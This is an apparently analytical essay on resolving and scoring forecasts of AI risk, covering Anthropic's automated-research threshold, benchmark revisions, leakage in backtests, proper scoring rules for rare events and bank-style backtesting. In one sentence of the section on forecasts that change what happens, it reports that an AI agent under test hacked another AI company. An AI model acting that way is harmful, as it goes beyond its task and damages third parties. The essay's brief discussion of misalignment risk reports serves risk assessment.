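Anthropic's threshold for automated research caused a different problem in November 2026. Under the company's policy, the threshold is met if the company can "observe or expect" a doubling of the baseline pace at which AI capabilities improve, and if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of that doubling. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows the company's statements about this threshold through successive versions of its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. On 2 November Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not because of what it had observed from current models.

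Suppose a question asked whether Anthropic would reach this threshold by the end of 2026. If the company's announcement settles the answer, it is Yes, and a 60% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16. If the doubling has to show up in observed progress, the answer is unclear, and a No would give the same forecast a score of 0.36. The *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the company's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. But most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed the threshold.

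Anthropic has a good reason to count expected progress when judging whether its threshold is met. As Zinner points out, a benchmark trend shows faster progress only after the research behind it has been done, so a company that waits for the trend may act too late. Expected progress is therefore a sensible trigger for precautions, but a poor way to resolve a forecasting question, because the forecast would be scored against another forecast. It would be better to ask separately whether Anthropic will declare the threshold met and whether observed progress will double.

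Outsiders would struggle to judge observed progress, though. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on most heavily, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The policy also compares the actual pace with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, which nobody observes. Asking for a probability distribution over the speed-up factor would at least mean that a forecast's CRPS hardly changed if the estimate were 2.03 instead of 1.97. But the question would still have to specify who estimates the factor and how.

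### Near misses

A question with precise criteria can still produce a ruling that feels wrong. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.

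On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The panel's organisers decided that this did not count, because the question was about restrictions on release and both models had already been released.

The strict ruling seems right. Some forecasters had expected a restriction to come late because governments usually regulate how people use a product, not whether a company may publish it. An order that limited access after release fits their reasoning, so counting it as a Yes would have penalised them for being right. But a reader who wants to know when governments will start to intervene learns little from a question that stays open after such an order. The organisers could have addressed both concerns by also asking about restrictions on access after release. Adding that question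 now would not help grade the original forecasts, since nobody gave a probability for it before 12 June.

### Claims without numbers

Companies' risk reports mostly avoid these disputes because they don't make forecasts that anyone could grade. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk that misaligned models (models with goals their developers did not intend) would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". This claim is consistent with both a year without a catastrophe and a year with one, because very unlikely events sometimes happen. A grader needs a probability, a defined event and a deadline to calculate any score.

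Verbal ratings also make it hard to tell how much a company's risk estimate has changed. In August 2026 Anthropic raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models. The new rating might mean a risk 50% higher than before or ten times higher.

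An outside reviewer and a developer can agree that a risk is "low" for different reasons and with probabilities that differ by a factor of ten, so their agreement doesn't show what probability either would give. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they assessed the company's argument and not an outcome.

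The vagueness gets worse when a report combines several claims. Anthropic calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice, and "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent the resulting catastrophe. These phrases could reasonably mean 1% and 60%, in which case the risk from this source is at most 1% × 40% = 0.4%. They could also reasonably mean 5% and 55%, in which case it is at most 5% × 45% = 2.25%, more than five times as high.

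Anthropic could partly fix this by attaching probabilities to the claims that outsiders can check soonest. For example, it says its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. To make that claim gradable, it could state the probability that a named evaluator, using a specified test, will find such a capability in a specified model within a year.

### Measuring instruments that change

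The test behind a benchmark question's numbers can change before the deadline. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones from public data and became an audit of that data. The audit covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026, with particular attention to METR's "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete half the time.

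METR has revised the set of tasks behind this measure. Costa compared seven systems scored on both version 1.0 and version 1.1 and fitted a line to the logarithms of their horizons. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor, leaving growth rates unchanged. The slope was 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390), so the proportional gaps between systems are wider on the new version.

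Suppose a forecaster predicted that the longest horizon would grow eightfold, and on version 1.0 it did. At Costa's slope, version 1.1 would show growth of 8^1.206, or about 12 times. Someone who graded her on the new version would conclude that she had badly underestimated progress. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to growth of about 8 and 18 times, so seven systems are too few for a reliable correction. Costa estimates that detecting a slope only 10% away from 1 would require about 31 systems scored on both versions. An organiser can avoid the problem by specifying the version in the question and asking the testers to keep running it until the deadline.

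Forecasters also have little data linking AI's inputs to its abilities. Many forecasts extrapolate from training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a system. Costa found compute estimates for 43 of the 62 systems and METR horizons for 26, but only seven systems had both. Developers often don't disclose compute for closed systems (those whose internal parameters are not public), and none of the 35 open systems in the audit had a METR horizon. A backtest of a compute-based forecast therefore relies on the few systems whose developers disclosed enough.

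METR's programme also supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, or 73%. If its tasks suit AI systems unusually well, forecasts that look too cautious on one result will look too cautious on most of the others, and a grader could easily mistake one shared error for many independent signs of excess caution. Costa's sample is incomplete, so the percentages might differ in a fuller record.

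Even if the test doesn't change, organisers may announce a result that is incomplete or wrong. Epoch AI first reported a best 2025 score of 66.3% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and later corrected it to 72.6%. The median forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled the forecast's error. On RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems, the official result came from a model that had attempted only five of them. Question writers need to set a date after which corrections no longer count and say whether a partial result is acceptable.

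### Later information in the test

When researchers rerun a forecasting model on past events, they also have to fix which information the model can use. This is difficult even for ordinary data. Paleka and colleagues cite the energy company Enron, which in 2002 drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many databases no longer show the original figures, so a trading model tested on "1999 data" may use numbers that nobody had in 1999. A backtest of a 2025 AI forecast would have the same fault if it used horizons that METR recalculated in 2026.

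Language models can also pick up later information through searches limited to earlier dates. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to dates before 2020 and got pages about US politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. One result had the wrong date. Another was an old page about the Electoral College, which the search engine presumably ranked highly because of later information. Filtering out later pages would not exclude this one, since the page itself was old. Paleka and colleagues suggest using an older or simpler search method, which may find less useful material.

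The model may also have learned about the events during training. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff to warn users about stale answers, not to support forecasting tests. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, responded that it had no knowledge of any meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When a prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered that they had met on 15 November. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that the answer could have been a guess, because the press was already discussing a possible visit in October. They recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's release.

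The choice of questions can also reveal answers, as in the Queen Elizabeth example. One published test set contained questions that had resolved by January 2024. One of them asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could only have resolved that early if the answer was Yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that at least 3.8% of the questions in that set, and at least 10% in another, had this flaw. It would be especially common in tests about AI danger, where many questions ask whether something will happen by 2030 or 2040. A fair test would exclude each of these questions until its deadline, even if the event has already happened.

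Researchers sometimes write the questions after the events, using news reports, which mostly cover things that did happen. In one such set, simple classifiers could answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly by exploiting shortcuts in the questions. A model can also copy human forecasts. People had been betting since May 2023 on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, so a language model that matched their accuracy may only have copied their odds.

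### Forecasts that change what happens

Unlike a forecast of rain, a forecast of an AI disaster may lead people to prevent it. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal tests showed significant progress in coding and cybersecurity. Eleven days later, X-Risk Daily reports, the company said it would slow its development of models after an AI agent it was testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI was responding to test results and an incident rather than a published forecast, but a credible forecast could have the same effect. Someone who had predicted a major cyberattack by Astra might then have been right about the danger but still scored badly.

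This also undermines the guarantee that honest forecasts get the best expected score. Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a respected forecaster puts the risk of an attack at 5% or more. The risk is 2% with the safeguards and 10% without them. Any forecast of 5% or more therefore makes the risk 2%, and any lower forecast leaves it at 10%, so no number she publishes can be accurate. Her expected Brier score is 0.026 if she says 10% and 0.096 if she says 2%. She gets the best (lowest) expected score, 0.0205, by saying exactly 5%, which triggers the safeguards but isn't the risk in either case.

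Conditional questions are a partial remedy. The forecaster can give 10% for an attack without the safeguards and 2% for an attack with them, and the grader scores only the forecast whose condition is met. But if warnings work, a high forecast will usually lead to safeguards, so the forecast for an attack without them will rarely get a score. Under Abaluck's proposal, for instance, a high enough forecast of disaster triggers a pause, so the most important forecasts would never get a score. A regulator could test them only by sometimes allowing a release despite the warning, which would be hard to defend.

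Conditional forecasts are also easy to misread as causal claims. A forecaster may give a lower probability of disaster for releases without safeguards because developers tend to skip safeguards on models they already consider safe. This does not imply that safeguards make a model more dangerous.

When a forecast is conditional, someone also has to judge whether its condition was met. The median expert on the LEAP panel predicted that Americans will report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2031 if AI progress through 2030 is slow, and $70 billion if it is rapid. The FBI's figure may be clear enough, but which kind of progress occurred is a separate judgment. A judge who treats high losses as a sign of rapid progress would be using the outcome to choose which forecast to grade. Whatever the judge decides, the $24 billion difference between the two forecasts can't be scored, just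 as causal uplift can't.

Asking about capability and harm separately avoids some of these problems. The capability question could be whether a model, with its safeguards switched off, will complete a specified attack in a test environment by a given date. The harm question could be whether real attacks of that kind will cause serious losses, given that the capability exists. Safeguards added at release affect only the answer to the harm question.

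Separate questions also make it easier to tell forecasters apart. Suppose two forecasters put the overall risk of harm at 6%. One gives the capability a 60% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of leading to harm if it does, while the other gives 10% and 60%. If the capability arrives and no harm follows, both get a Brier score of 0.0036 on the overall question. But the first gets 0.16 on the capability question and 0.01 on the conditional harm question, while the second gets 0.81 and 0.36. The two questions aren't completely separate, because a company that heeds a warning may delay the capability, as OpenAI did when it paused work on Astra.

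### What a good question states

The table shows how an organiser might turn "Will a government restrict an AI model?" into a question that a stranger could resolve. The wording is invented.

| Item | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Event | The US, the UK or the EU issues a binding order that stops a developer from offering a general-purpose AI model to some or all of the public |
| Reason for the order | The order cites a risk of serious harm to public safety |
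| Near misses | Orders issued before and after a model's first release count as separate questions; voluntary delays count for neither |
| Dates | Forecasts close on 31 December 2026; the order must take effect during 2027; the judges rule by 31 March 2028, and later corrections don't count |
| Evidence | The text of the order or, if it is secret, reports from two named news agencies |
| Judges | Three named people with no financial interest in AI developers, who rule without seeing the forecasts |
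| If an institution changes | Orders from a successor agency count; the organisers publish any question they void, with its forecasts |
| Score | The Brier score of the last forecast before closing, alongside the score of a baseline chosen by the same date |

The judges are needed because no question wording covers every case. Few people writing questions in May 2026 would have thought to mention an order that barred only foreign nationals from using models that were already available.

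A benchmark question needs further details. Costa's list for a defensible forecast includes the benchmark's version, how its scores relate to earlier versions, the exact model, its tools, its computing budget and the person or system that judges its answers. Forecasters who extrapolate from a trend should also say which systems the trend comes from, what data are missing and how many measurements share a source. Costa also wants the rules of the backtest settled in advance, including how to score the forecast if the benchmark changes.

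## How should forecasts of rare and extreme outcomes be scored?

Suppose three forecasters give probabilities of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% that an AI-enabled attack will kill at least 1,000 people next year. The highest forecast is 100 times the lowest, but a grader's ability to distinguish between them depends partly on the scoring rule and mostly on whether the attack happens.

### Very small probabilities

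| Forecast | Brier, no attack | Brier, attack | Log, no attack | Log, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 9.21 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.9980 | 0.0010 | 6.91 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.0101 | 4.61 |

If there is no attack, all three get nearly perfect scores under both rules. If there is one, their Brier scores still differ by only 0.02. On an ordinary question that resolves Yes, saying 70% instead of 60% improves the Brier score by 0.07. When Brier scores are averaged over a mixed set of questions, the ordinary ones can therefore easily decide the ranking, even in the year of the attack.

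The log score depends on ratios between probabilities. Each time a forecaster divides her probability by ten, she adds about 2.3 to her penalty if the event happens. A forecast of exactly 0% then gets an infinite penalty, which no number of good forecasts can offset.

The two rules can also rank forecasters differently over a long series of similar questions. Suppose 5 of 1,000 comparable AI systems (0.5%) cause a serious incident. One forecaster gave every system a 0.1% chance, a fifth of the actual rate, and another gave every system 1%, twice the actual rate. The first forecaster gets a slightly better Brier score (0.00499 against 0.00500) because 0.1% is closer to 0.5% in absolute terms. The second gets a better log score (0.0330 against 0.0355).

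*The problem with the Brier score* (Jewson, 2004) shows that if an event happens one time in ten, a constant forecast of 0% gets a better expected Brier score than one of 25%. Jewson considers the 0% forecast a disaster and wants meteorologists to stop using the Brier score. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) gives the general rule that, for any event with a probability below 50%, a forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true probability. This follows from the (p − q)² term in the expected score, where p is the forecast and q is the true probability. The term equals q² when p = 0 and exceeds q² when p is above 2q.

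The log score and the Brier score are both proper, so they differ only in how they rank wrong forecasts. Serafini and colleagues think the choice should depend on the use. They suggest that the log score may be better for alarm systems, where overconfidence can lead to deaths, and that the Brier score is suitable where overconfidence is less dangerous. By that reasoning, the log score is the right choice for forecasts of AI catastrophe.

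The log score does not build in a margin of safety, though. If the true probability is 0.1%, a forecast of 1% has an expected penalty 0.0067 above the minimum, while a forecast of 0.01% is only 0.0014 above it. Exaggerating tenfold therefore costs almost five times as much as understating tenfold. (Under the Brier score it costs 100 times as much.)

Doubtful rulings also matter more at these probabilities. If there is a 1% chance that the judges will wrongly rule that an attack met the criteria, a forecaster should put the probability of that ruling at about 1%, even if she thinks the probability of an attack is only 0.01%. If she reports 0.01% and the judges make that mistake, the penalty to her log score may be too large for her other forecasts to offset. An organiser can cap the penalty by announcing beforehand that any forecast below, say, 0.01% will count as 0.01%, but then forecasts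 of one in ten thousand and one in a million will receive the same score.

Some attempts to avoid these problems have made things worse. Earthquake researchers have ranked models with a "parimutuel gambling score", which treats each model's forecasts as bets on the outcomes and divides the pot among the models. Serafini and colleagues prove that this score is improper with three or more models. It can also mislead when graders use it to compare each model with a common reference. If the true probability is 0.1% and the reference model's forecast is 0.4%, a competitor gets the best expected score by forecasting 0%. AI forecasting tournaments can safely subtract the crowd's score from each forecaster's score, provided her own forecast doesn't affect the crowd's. Dividing a shared pot isn't safe in the same way, because her forecast changes the terms of the bet.

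### The forecaster's dilemma

When people judge forecasts only on the extreme events that happened, always predicting calamity becomes a good strategy. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this problem with two cases. After the 2008 financial crisis, the press attributed superior judgement to economists who had foreseen it. In 2012, an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to prison over their failure to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, although the scientists were later acquitted.

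An invented example shows how badly this can go wrong. Of 100 companies that use AI agents, 20 have weak security and each of these has a 20% chance of a serious incident. The other 80 each have a 1.25% chance. Carla forecasts exactly these probabilities, while Dan forecasts 90% for every company. Five incidents follow, four of them at companies with weak security.

| Cases the grader looks at | Carla's average Brier score | Dan's average Brier score |
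|---|---|---|
| The 5 companies with incidents | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| All 100 companies | 0.04 | 0.77 |

An inquiry into the five incidents would conclude that Dan saw them coming and Carla didn't. Dan's 95 false alarms never enter the comparison.

Scoring forecasts of quantities only on extreme outcomes also rewards exaggeration. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared an ideal forecaster with an "extremist" who always adds 2.5 standard deviations to the ideal forecast. Over all outcomes, the average absolute error was 0.64 for the ideal forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an average error of 1.16 compared with the ideal forecaster's 1.35. This reversal disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, because a good forecaster then predicts most of the extremes. AI incidents are probably not that predictable.

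Scoring every case but giving disasters extra weight encourages forecasters to overstate the probability of disaster. Suppose a grader multiplies the Brier score by 100 whenever a disaster happens. A forecaster who believes the probability is 1% then minimises her expected penalty by reporting 100 × 0.01 / (100 × 0.01 + 0.99), or about 50%. In *Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails*, Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2011) found the same fault in earlier weighted versions of the log score, which favoured forecasts with more probability in the region of interest.

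Even a sensible reviewer can accidentally bias an evaluation by choosing cases based on their outcomes. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that checks its demand forecast after selling out of strawberries by midday. Calibrated forecasts will look too low on such days because the shop picked days with high demand. Reviewers introduce the same bias when they start from a list of AI incidents and check which experts warned about them.

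A reviewer can safely select cases by the forecast, for example by taking every company to which a forecaster gave at least a 20% chance of an incident and counting the incidents. Carla gave 20% to each of 20 companies, and four had incidents, as her forecasts implied. Dan gave 90% to each of 100 companies, which implied 90 incidents, but only five had one.

### Scores that concentrate on the tail

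A grader who cares mostly about large losses can put the weight on thresholds instead of outcomes. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, developed this approach for the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The threshold-weighted version is

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) × (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Here F(z) is the stated probability that the outcome y will be at or below z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is at or below z and 0 otherwise. The squared term is the Brier score for threshold z. If w(z) is 1 everywhere, the formula gives the ordinary CRPS. A grader interested in losses above a threshold t can set w(z) to 1 from t upwards and 0 below. The weights don't depend on the outcome, so the score stays proper, and years without a large loss still count towards it.

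*Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds* (2024) explains that an equivalent method is to raise every forecast and actual loss below t to t, then calculate the ordinary CRPS. The score then depends on the forecast probability of exceeding t, but not on how the forecast spreads probability below t. *Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024) applies this score to an AI weather model because the score penalizes both missing extremes and predicting too many.

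Diks and colleagues adapted the log score in a similar way. With f for the forecast's probability density, their censored likelihood score is

−ln f(y) if y > t, and −ln F(t) if y ≤ t.

A year with losses below the threshold tests only the forecast probability of staying below it, while a year with losses above it also tests the forecast size of the loss. They also proposed a conditional likelihood score, which divides f(y) by the forecast probability of passing the threshold and ignores years below it. This score tests forecasts of how big large losses are, but not of how often they happen.

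A third option is the pinball loss at a high percentile, such as the 95th or 99th. The ordinary CRPS is twice the average pinball loss over all percentiles, so a grader can also give the upper percentiles more weight in that average.

To illustrate these scores, suppose Eva and Finn forecast annual losses from AI-enabled cyberattacks. Eva gives a 99% chance of $4 billion and a 1% chance of $20 billion. Finn gives 90% to $6 billion, 8% to $20 billion and 2% to $50 billion. Each repeats their forecast every year for ten years. Losses are $4 billion in nine of the years and $20 billion in the other. The grader has chosen a threshold of $10 billion.

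In a quiet year, Eva's threshold-weighted penalty is 0.01² × 10 = 0.001, because she gave a 1% chance of exceeding each threshold between $10 billion and $20 billion. Finn's is 0.10² × 10 + 0.02² × 30 = 0.112. In the bad year, Eva's is 0.99² × 10 = 9.80 and Finn's is 0.90² × 10 + 0.02² × 30 = 8.11.

| Score, averaged over ten years | Eva | Finn |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CRPS | 1.57 | 3.07 |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS, from $10 billion | 0.98 | 0.91 |
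| Censored likelihood, from $10 billion | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Pinball loss at the 95th percentile | 1.52 | 0.72 |

(The censored likelihood row uses the probability of each listed loss because these forecasts have no density.) Eva wins on the ordinary CRPS, mostly because Finn was $2 billion too high in every quiet year. That error would matter little to someone deciding how much disaster insurance to buy, and Finn wins on the three scores that focus on large losses.

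The weighted scores differ in how heavily they penalize surprises. If the bad year had cost $50 billion, which Eva considered impossible, her censored likelihood penalty would have been infinite, but her threshold-weighted CRPS for that year would have been 39.8, against Finn's 36.9. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts* (2022) points out that the threshold-weighted CRPS also has the practical advantage of not jumping at the threshold. If investigators revise a loss from $9.9 billion to $10.1 billion, the score barely changes. That seems useful for AI losses, which may be uncertain for years.

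Experts who give a single expected loss instead of a distribution are harder to grade this way. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) examines a version of squared error that counts only the part above a threshold. With a $10 billion threshold, a forecast of $8 billion receives a penalty of 4 if losses are $12 billion, while a forecast of $12 billion receives a penalty of 12 if losses are $8 billion. The score remains consistent for the mean, but it penalises this false alarm three times as much as the equivalent miss, which may encourage forecasters to be less extreme.

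### What a weight can't do

Finn wins only because of the one bad year. In the nine quiet years, Eva's threshold-weighted penalty was less than a hundredth of his. Weighting makes the bad year count for more, but one such year is far too few to show who understands the tail better.

The result also depends on the threshold. If the grader had started the weight at $20 billion, Eva would have scored a perfect 0 every year and Finn 0.012, because no loss exceeded $20 billion and only Finn had said that one might. A grader who knows the losses can therefore choose the winner by choosing the threshold. The threshold needs to be set in the rules before anyone sees the outcomes, preferably based on something outside the data, such as the largest loss that insurers could cover.

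Weighting doesn't generally make it easier to detect a bad forecast either. Lerch and colleagues tested whether various scores could distinguish a correct normal distribution from a wrong one with heavier tails, using samples with about five observations in the tail region. For thresholds far out in the tail, the ordinary log score had much higher power than the weighted scores. When one of the two forecasts is exactly right, the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that the best test uses the likelihood of all the data, and weighting discards some of that information. *Localizing strictly proper scoring rules* argues that censoring, as in the score by Diks and colleagues, preserves information useful for comparing forecasts within a chosen region. That makes censoring a good way to focus on the tail, but it doesn't make up for a lack of tail data.

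In practice, no AI forecast will be exactly right, and one may be better for ordinary years while another is better for disasters. A grader should probably report separate scores for ordinary years and for disasters. Good scores in ordinary years are evidence about the tail only if there is reason to think the same process produces small and large losses.

### Checking frequency and size

Scores compare forecasters, but a regulator may want to know whether one forecaster's tail is reliable. Brehmer and Strokorb proved that no score is guaranteed to detect a wrong tail. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) shows that using several scores together doesn't solve this problem. It proposes directly checking how often outcomes pass a high threshold and how far they go beyond it.

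Suppose a forecaster gives each of 400 companies a probability that AI-enabled attacks will cost it more than $10 million next year, and the probabilities add up to 10. The occurrence ratio is the number of companies that pass the threshold divided by this expected number, and it should be close to 1. If 16 companies pass, the ratio is 16/10 = 1.6, so she underestimated how often losses would exceed $10 million.

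To check severity, the grader takes each company that passed the threshold and calculates

[F(y) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)],

which is the share of the forecast's probability above the threshold that lies between the threshold and the actual loss. If she gave a company a 4% chance of losing more than $10 million and a 1% chance of losing more than $30 million, an actual loss of $30 million gives 0.03/0.04 = 0.75. With good forecasts these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 4 of the 16 should exceed 0.75. If 12 do, the large losses are worse than she expected.

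A forecaster can pass either check and fail the other. If she gives every loss above $10 million half its true probability, she still passes the severity check, because the relative probabilities of those losses are right. She might instead know how many companies are fragile but not which ones. Her probabilities then add up to the right total, but the largest losses occur at companies where she expected small ones.

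Allen and colleagues tried the checks on 81,548 one-day rain forecasts for 112 weather stations in central Europe. They corrected a weather model's output in two ways, one using a logistic distribution and the other a generalised extreme value distribution, which allows for heavier tails. The logistic forecasts had about a 1% better CRPS, but for rainfall above 10 or 15 mm they failed both checks decisively because their tails were too light. The extreme value forecasts did much better. At 15 mm, they passed the severity check easily (p = 0.83) but were borderline on occurrence (p = 0.04).

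A grader who relied on CRPS would have chosen the forecasts with the worse tail. Roughly 400 of the forecasts concerned rainfall above 15 mm, but no one has data on a comparable number of AI disasters. For now, checks of tail calibration would suit more frequent harms, such as moderate losses across many companies. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) penalizes miscalibrated tails while training the forecasting model, which also requires many past extremes.

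Like ordinary calibration, tail calibration doesn't show that a forecast is informative, since someone who gives every company the same long-run distribution of losses can pass both checks. Allen and colleagues suggest grouping the cases by information the forecaster could have used and repeating the checks in each group. If companies were grouped by security practices, that single forecast would be too high for careful companies and too low for careless ones.

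### Do more capable models forecast better?

The choice of score can reverse whether more capable models appear to be better or worse forecasters. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested language models on simulated games of FreeCiv, a strategy game. Each model read a report on a game in progress and predicted quantities such as a civilisation's treasury or population several turns later, giving five percentiles from the 10th to the 90th. It also answered yes-or-no questions about the same games. The researchers then measured the rank correlation between the models' accuracy and their general ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. This correlation is +1 if ranking the models by ability and by accuracy gives the same order, and −1 if it gives opposite orders.

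The correlation was +0.45 across 27 models on the yes-or-no questions, which were scored with Brier, and −0.42 across 28 models on the numerical questions, which were scored with CRPS at the longest horizon. To rule out the question format as the cause, the researchers converted the numerical forecasts into probabilities of exceeding the median outcome and scored those with Brier. For the four quantities that often fell during a game, the same forecasts gave a correlation of +0.50 with Brier and −0.51 with CRPS.

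The reversal seems to require fast growth that may suddenly stop. On 50 simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until an intervention, the correlation under CRPS was −0.62. On series with steady linear growth and a similar sudden drop, it was +0.61. Merrill and colleagues also found negative correlations for COVID-19 cases, US house prices and hyperinflation, but they had chosen those episodes because the trend broke. Their best real-world evidence comes from 1,339 measles seasons in US states from 1928 to 1962, which they did not select by severity. The correlation there fell from +0.64 two weeks ahead to −0.42 sixteen weeks ahead, though excluding the three Mistral models weakened the latter to about −0.20. Influenza showed no reversal.

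More capable models tended to extend the growth further in their 90th percentiles, while their 10th percentiles hardly changed. In a forecast of Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise them but still followed the trend, giving a median about seven million times too high.

CRPS adds up Brier scores, but it can give the opposite answer to Brier because it also covers thresholds far above anything that happened. On the measles data, the Brier correlation was positive at every threshold from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes, so the choice of the median as the threshold doesn't explain the disagreement. Suppose an epidemic produces 1,000 cases and a model gave a 10% chance of exceeding every number from 1,000 up to a million. The model's Brier score at each of those thresholds is 0.01, which looks excellent, but over 999,000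 thresholds these scores add up to a penalty of 9,990 cases, about ten times the size of the epidemic.

Merrill and colleagues recommend that tests of language models include CRPS, the log score, or Brier scores at a range of high thresholds. Their measles results suggest that the Brier scores work only if the thresholds go well beyond the 90th percentile.

I would not conclude from this that the more capable models had worse tails in every sense.

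On the measles data sixteen weeks ahead, only 21% of outcomes on average fell below the models' 90th percentiles, when 90% should have, so most of the upper bounds were too low. The more capable models came closer to 90%, but their average CRPS was worse because CRPS counts the size of each error, and a few very large overshoots can outweigh many better bounds. A health agency that pays for every unneeded hospital bed would care about those overshoots, while one that wants a reliable upper bound might still choose the more capable model.

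The finding matters for proposals such as Abaluck's, in which forecasting models would qualify to monitor AI developers by predicting common events well. AI incidents and losses could plausibly grow quickly and then level off when developers add safeguards or governments step in. If the qualifying test had only yes-or-no questions, a model could pass it and still badly misjudge how large losses might be. The test should therefore also include forecasts of the distributions of incident counts and losses, scored over the whole range.

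## Can AI forecasts be tested by counting exceptions, as banks' are?

Bank regulators usually judge whether a bank's risk forecasts are good enough to rely on by counting how often the bank lost more than its forecast bound, rather than by scoring the forecasts. This requires only the bounds and the outcomes, so an examiner could do the same with any AI forecast that comes with an upper bound.

### The Basel count

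The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) set out the method. Each day the bank uses its model to calculate a 99% Value at Risk (VaR), an amount that the next day's trading loss should exceed only 1% of the time. A day with a larger loss is an exception. Every quarter the bank counts its exceptions over the last twelve months, or about 250 trading days. A correct model produces on average 2.5 exceptions in that period.

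The count determines a multiplier. The regulator applies it to the bank's risk estimate to set the bank's capital, the funds it must hold against losses. The table compares the 1996 multipliers with those in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the current rules.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier, 1996 | Multiplier, current |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 |
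| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 |

Under the 1996 rules, a bank with a risk estimate of $100 million needed $300 million in capital in the green zone, $340 million after five exceptions and $400 million after ten. The current rules call the yellow zone amber and use lower multipliers, which rise in nearly the same proportions.

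The increase is meant to raise the bank's capital to about what a correct model would have required. Five exceptions in 250 days is a rate of 2%, which suggests that the bank's reported 99th percentile is really its 98th. If losses follow a normal distribution, the 99th percentile is about 13% higher than the 98th, and 13% of 3 is roughly 0.40. If losses had heavier tails, the increase would have to be larger.

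In 1996, a bank in the yellow zone was not penalized automatically, but it had to explain each exception and show why it should escape a penalty. The cause might be a fault in the model's basic integrity, such as a programmer dividing by 250 instead of 225, or the model might treat some instruments too crudely. The market might also have had a very bad day, or a trader might have changed the bank's positions after the model's calculation, in which case the loss is little evidence about the model. Ten exceptions led to the full increase almost regardless of the explanation. The only excuse the Basel Committee allowed was a major shift in the markets that produced many exceptions for the same reason, and only "under the most extraordinary circumstances".

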